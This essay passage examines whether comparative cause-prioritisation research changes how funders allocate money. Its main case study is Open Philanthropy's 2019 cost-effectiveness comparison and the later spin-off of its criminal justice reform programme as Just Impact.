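The best-documented example is Open Philanthropy's exit from American criminal justice reform. It began with Open Philanthropy's 2019 comparison, *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*. Staff looked at 33 large grants in science and American policy, worth $73 million in total, for which someone had roughly estimated cost-effectiveness in advance. All 33 passed the old 100x bar, but only eight, worth about $32 million, passed the new 1,000x bar. One malaria research grant made up more than half of that $32 million.

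The estimates were probably too generous, since programme officers usually made them for grants they already wanted to recommend. But the average, weighted by grant size, was slightly above 1,000, so a few large successes could have justified the whole set. Open Philanthropy planned no rapid change. Sempere (2022), in *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy’s Bet On Criminal Justice Reform*, observed that spending on criminal justice rose in 2019, perhaps at the expense of global health.

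The change came two years later, when Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, announced that the programme would leave Open Philanthropy after more than $130 million of grants over six years. They cited the 2019 comparison and said that future grants would shift further towards saving and improving lives in poorer countries. Open Philanthropy started the new organization, Just Impact, with about $50 million, a figure it later updated to $52 million over three and a half years. Yearly funding for criminal justice therefore initially fell by roughly a third, from an average of about $22 million to about $15 million. Robinson and Berger don't say how much global health gained.

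This is good evidence that a comparison can change a budget, because the funder gave the comparison as a reason. But the two programmes belonged to the same portfolio and both helped people alive today, so the staff could measure them in the same unit. The money stayed within one of the three broad causes used in the staffing count, and the comparison didn't cover animals or future generations.

Other examples are harder to judge. GiveWell's founders looked at several kinds of charity, including education, before settling on global health, and GiveWell directed $439 million in 2022. Much of that money may follow from the early comparison, but nobody knows where the donors would otherwise have given. The Cross-Cause Fund used its model to divide the $700,000 that Nenadov Webster reports from its first distribution, but some donors might have chosen a similar split without it. Outsiders can't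 check the case of Rethink Priorities' anonymous philanthropist. The largest recent shift, Coefficient Giving's growing spending on AI, doesn't seem to come from a new comparison of causes.

Coefficient Giving says it periodically reviews each of its funds and may expand one, make it independent or close it. These reviews could produce more cases like criminal justice. Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of whether comparative research has moved money between causes. 80,000 Hours warned in its early profile of the field that progress in this kind of research can be hard to detect.

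To tell whether research changed a funder's decisions, an evaluator would need to know how the funder planned to divide its money before seeing the research, how it divided the money afterwards, and what similar funders did without the research. Funders rarely publish these initial plans. Open Philanthropy's 2018 plan to give at least half its money to the long-term future is an exception, but so much else has changed since then that it would be hard to isolate the effect of any one study.
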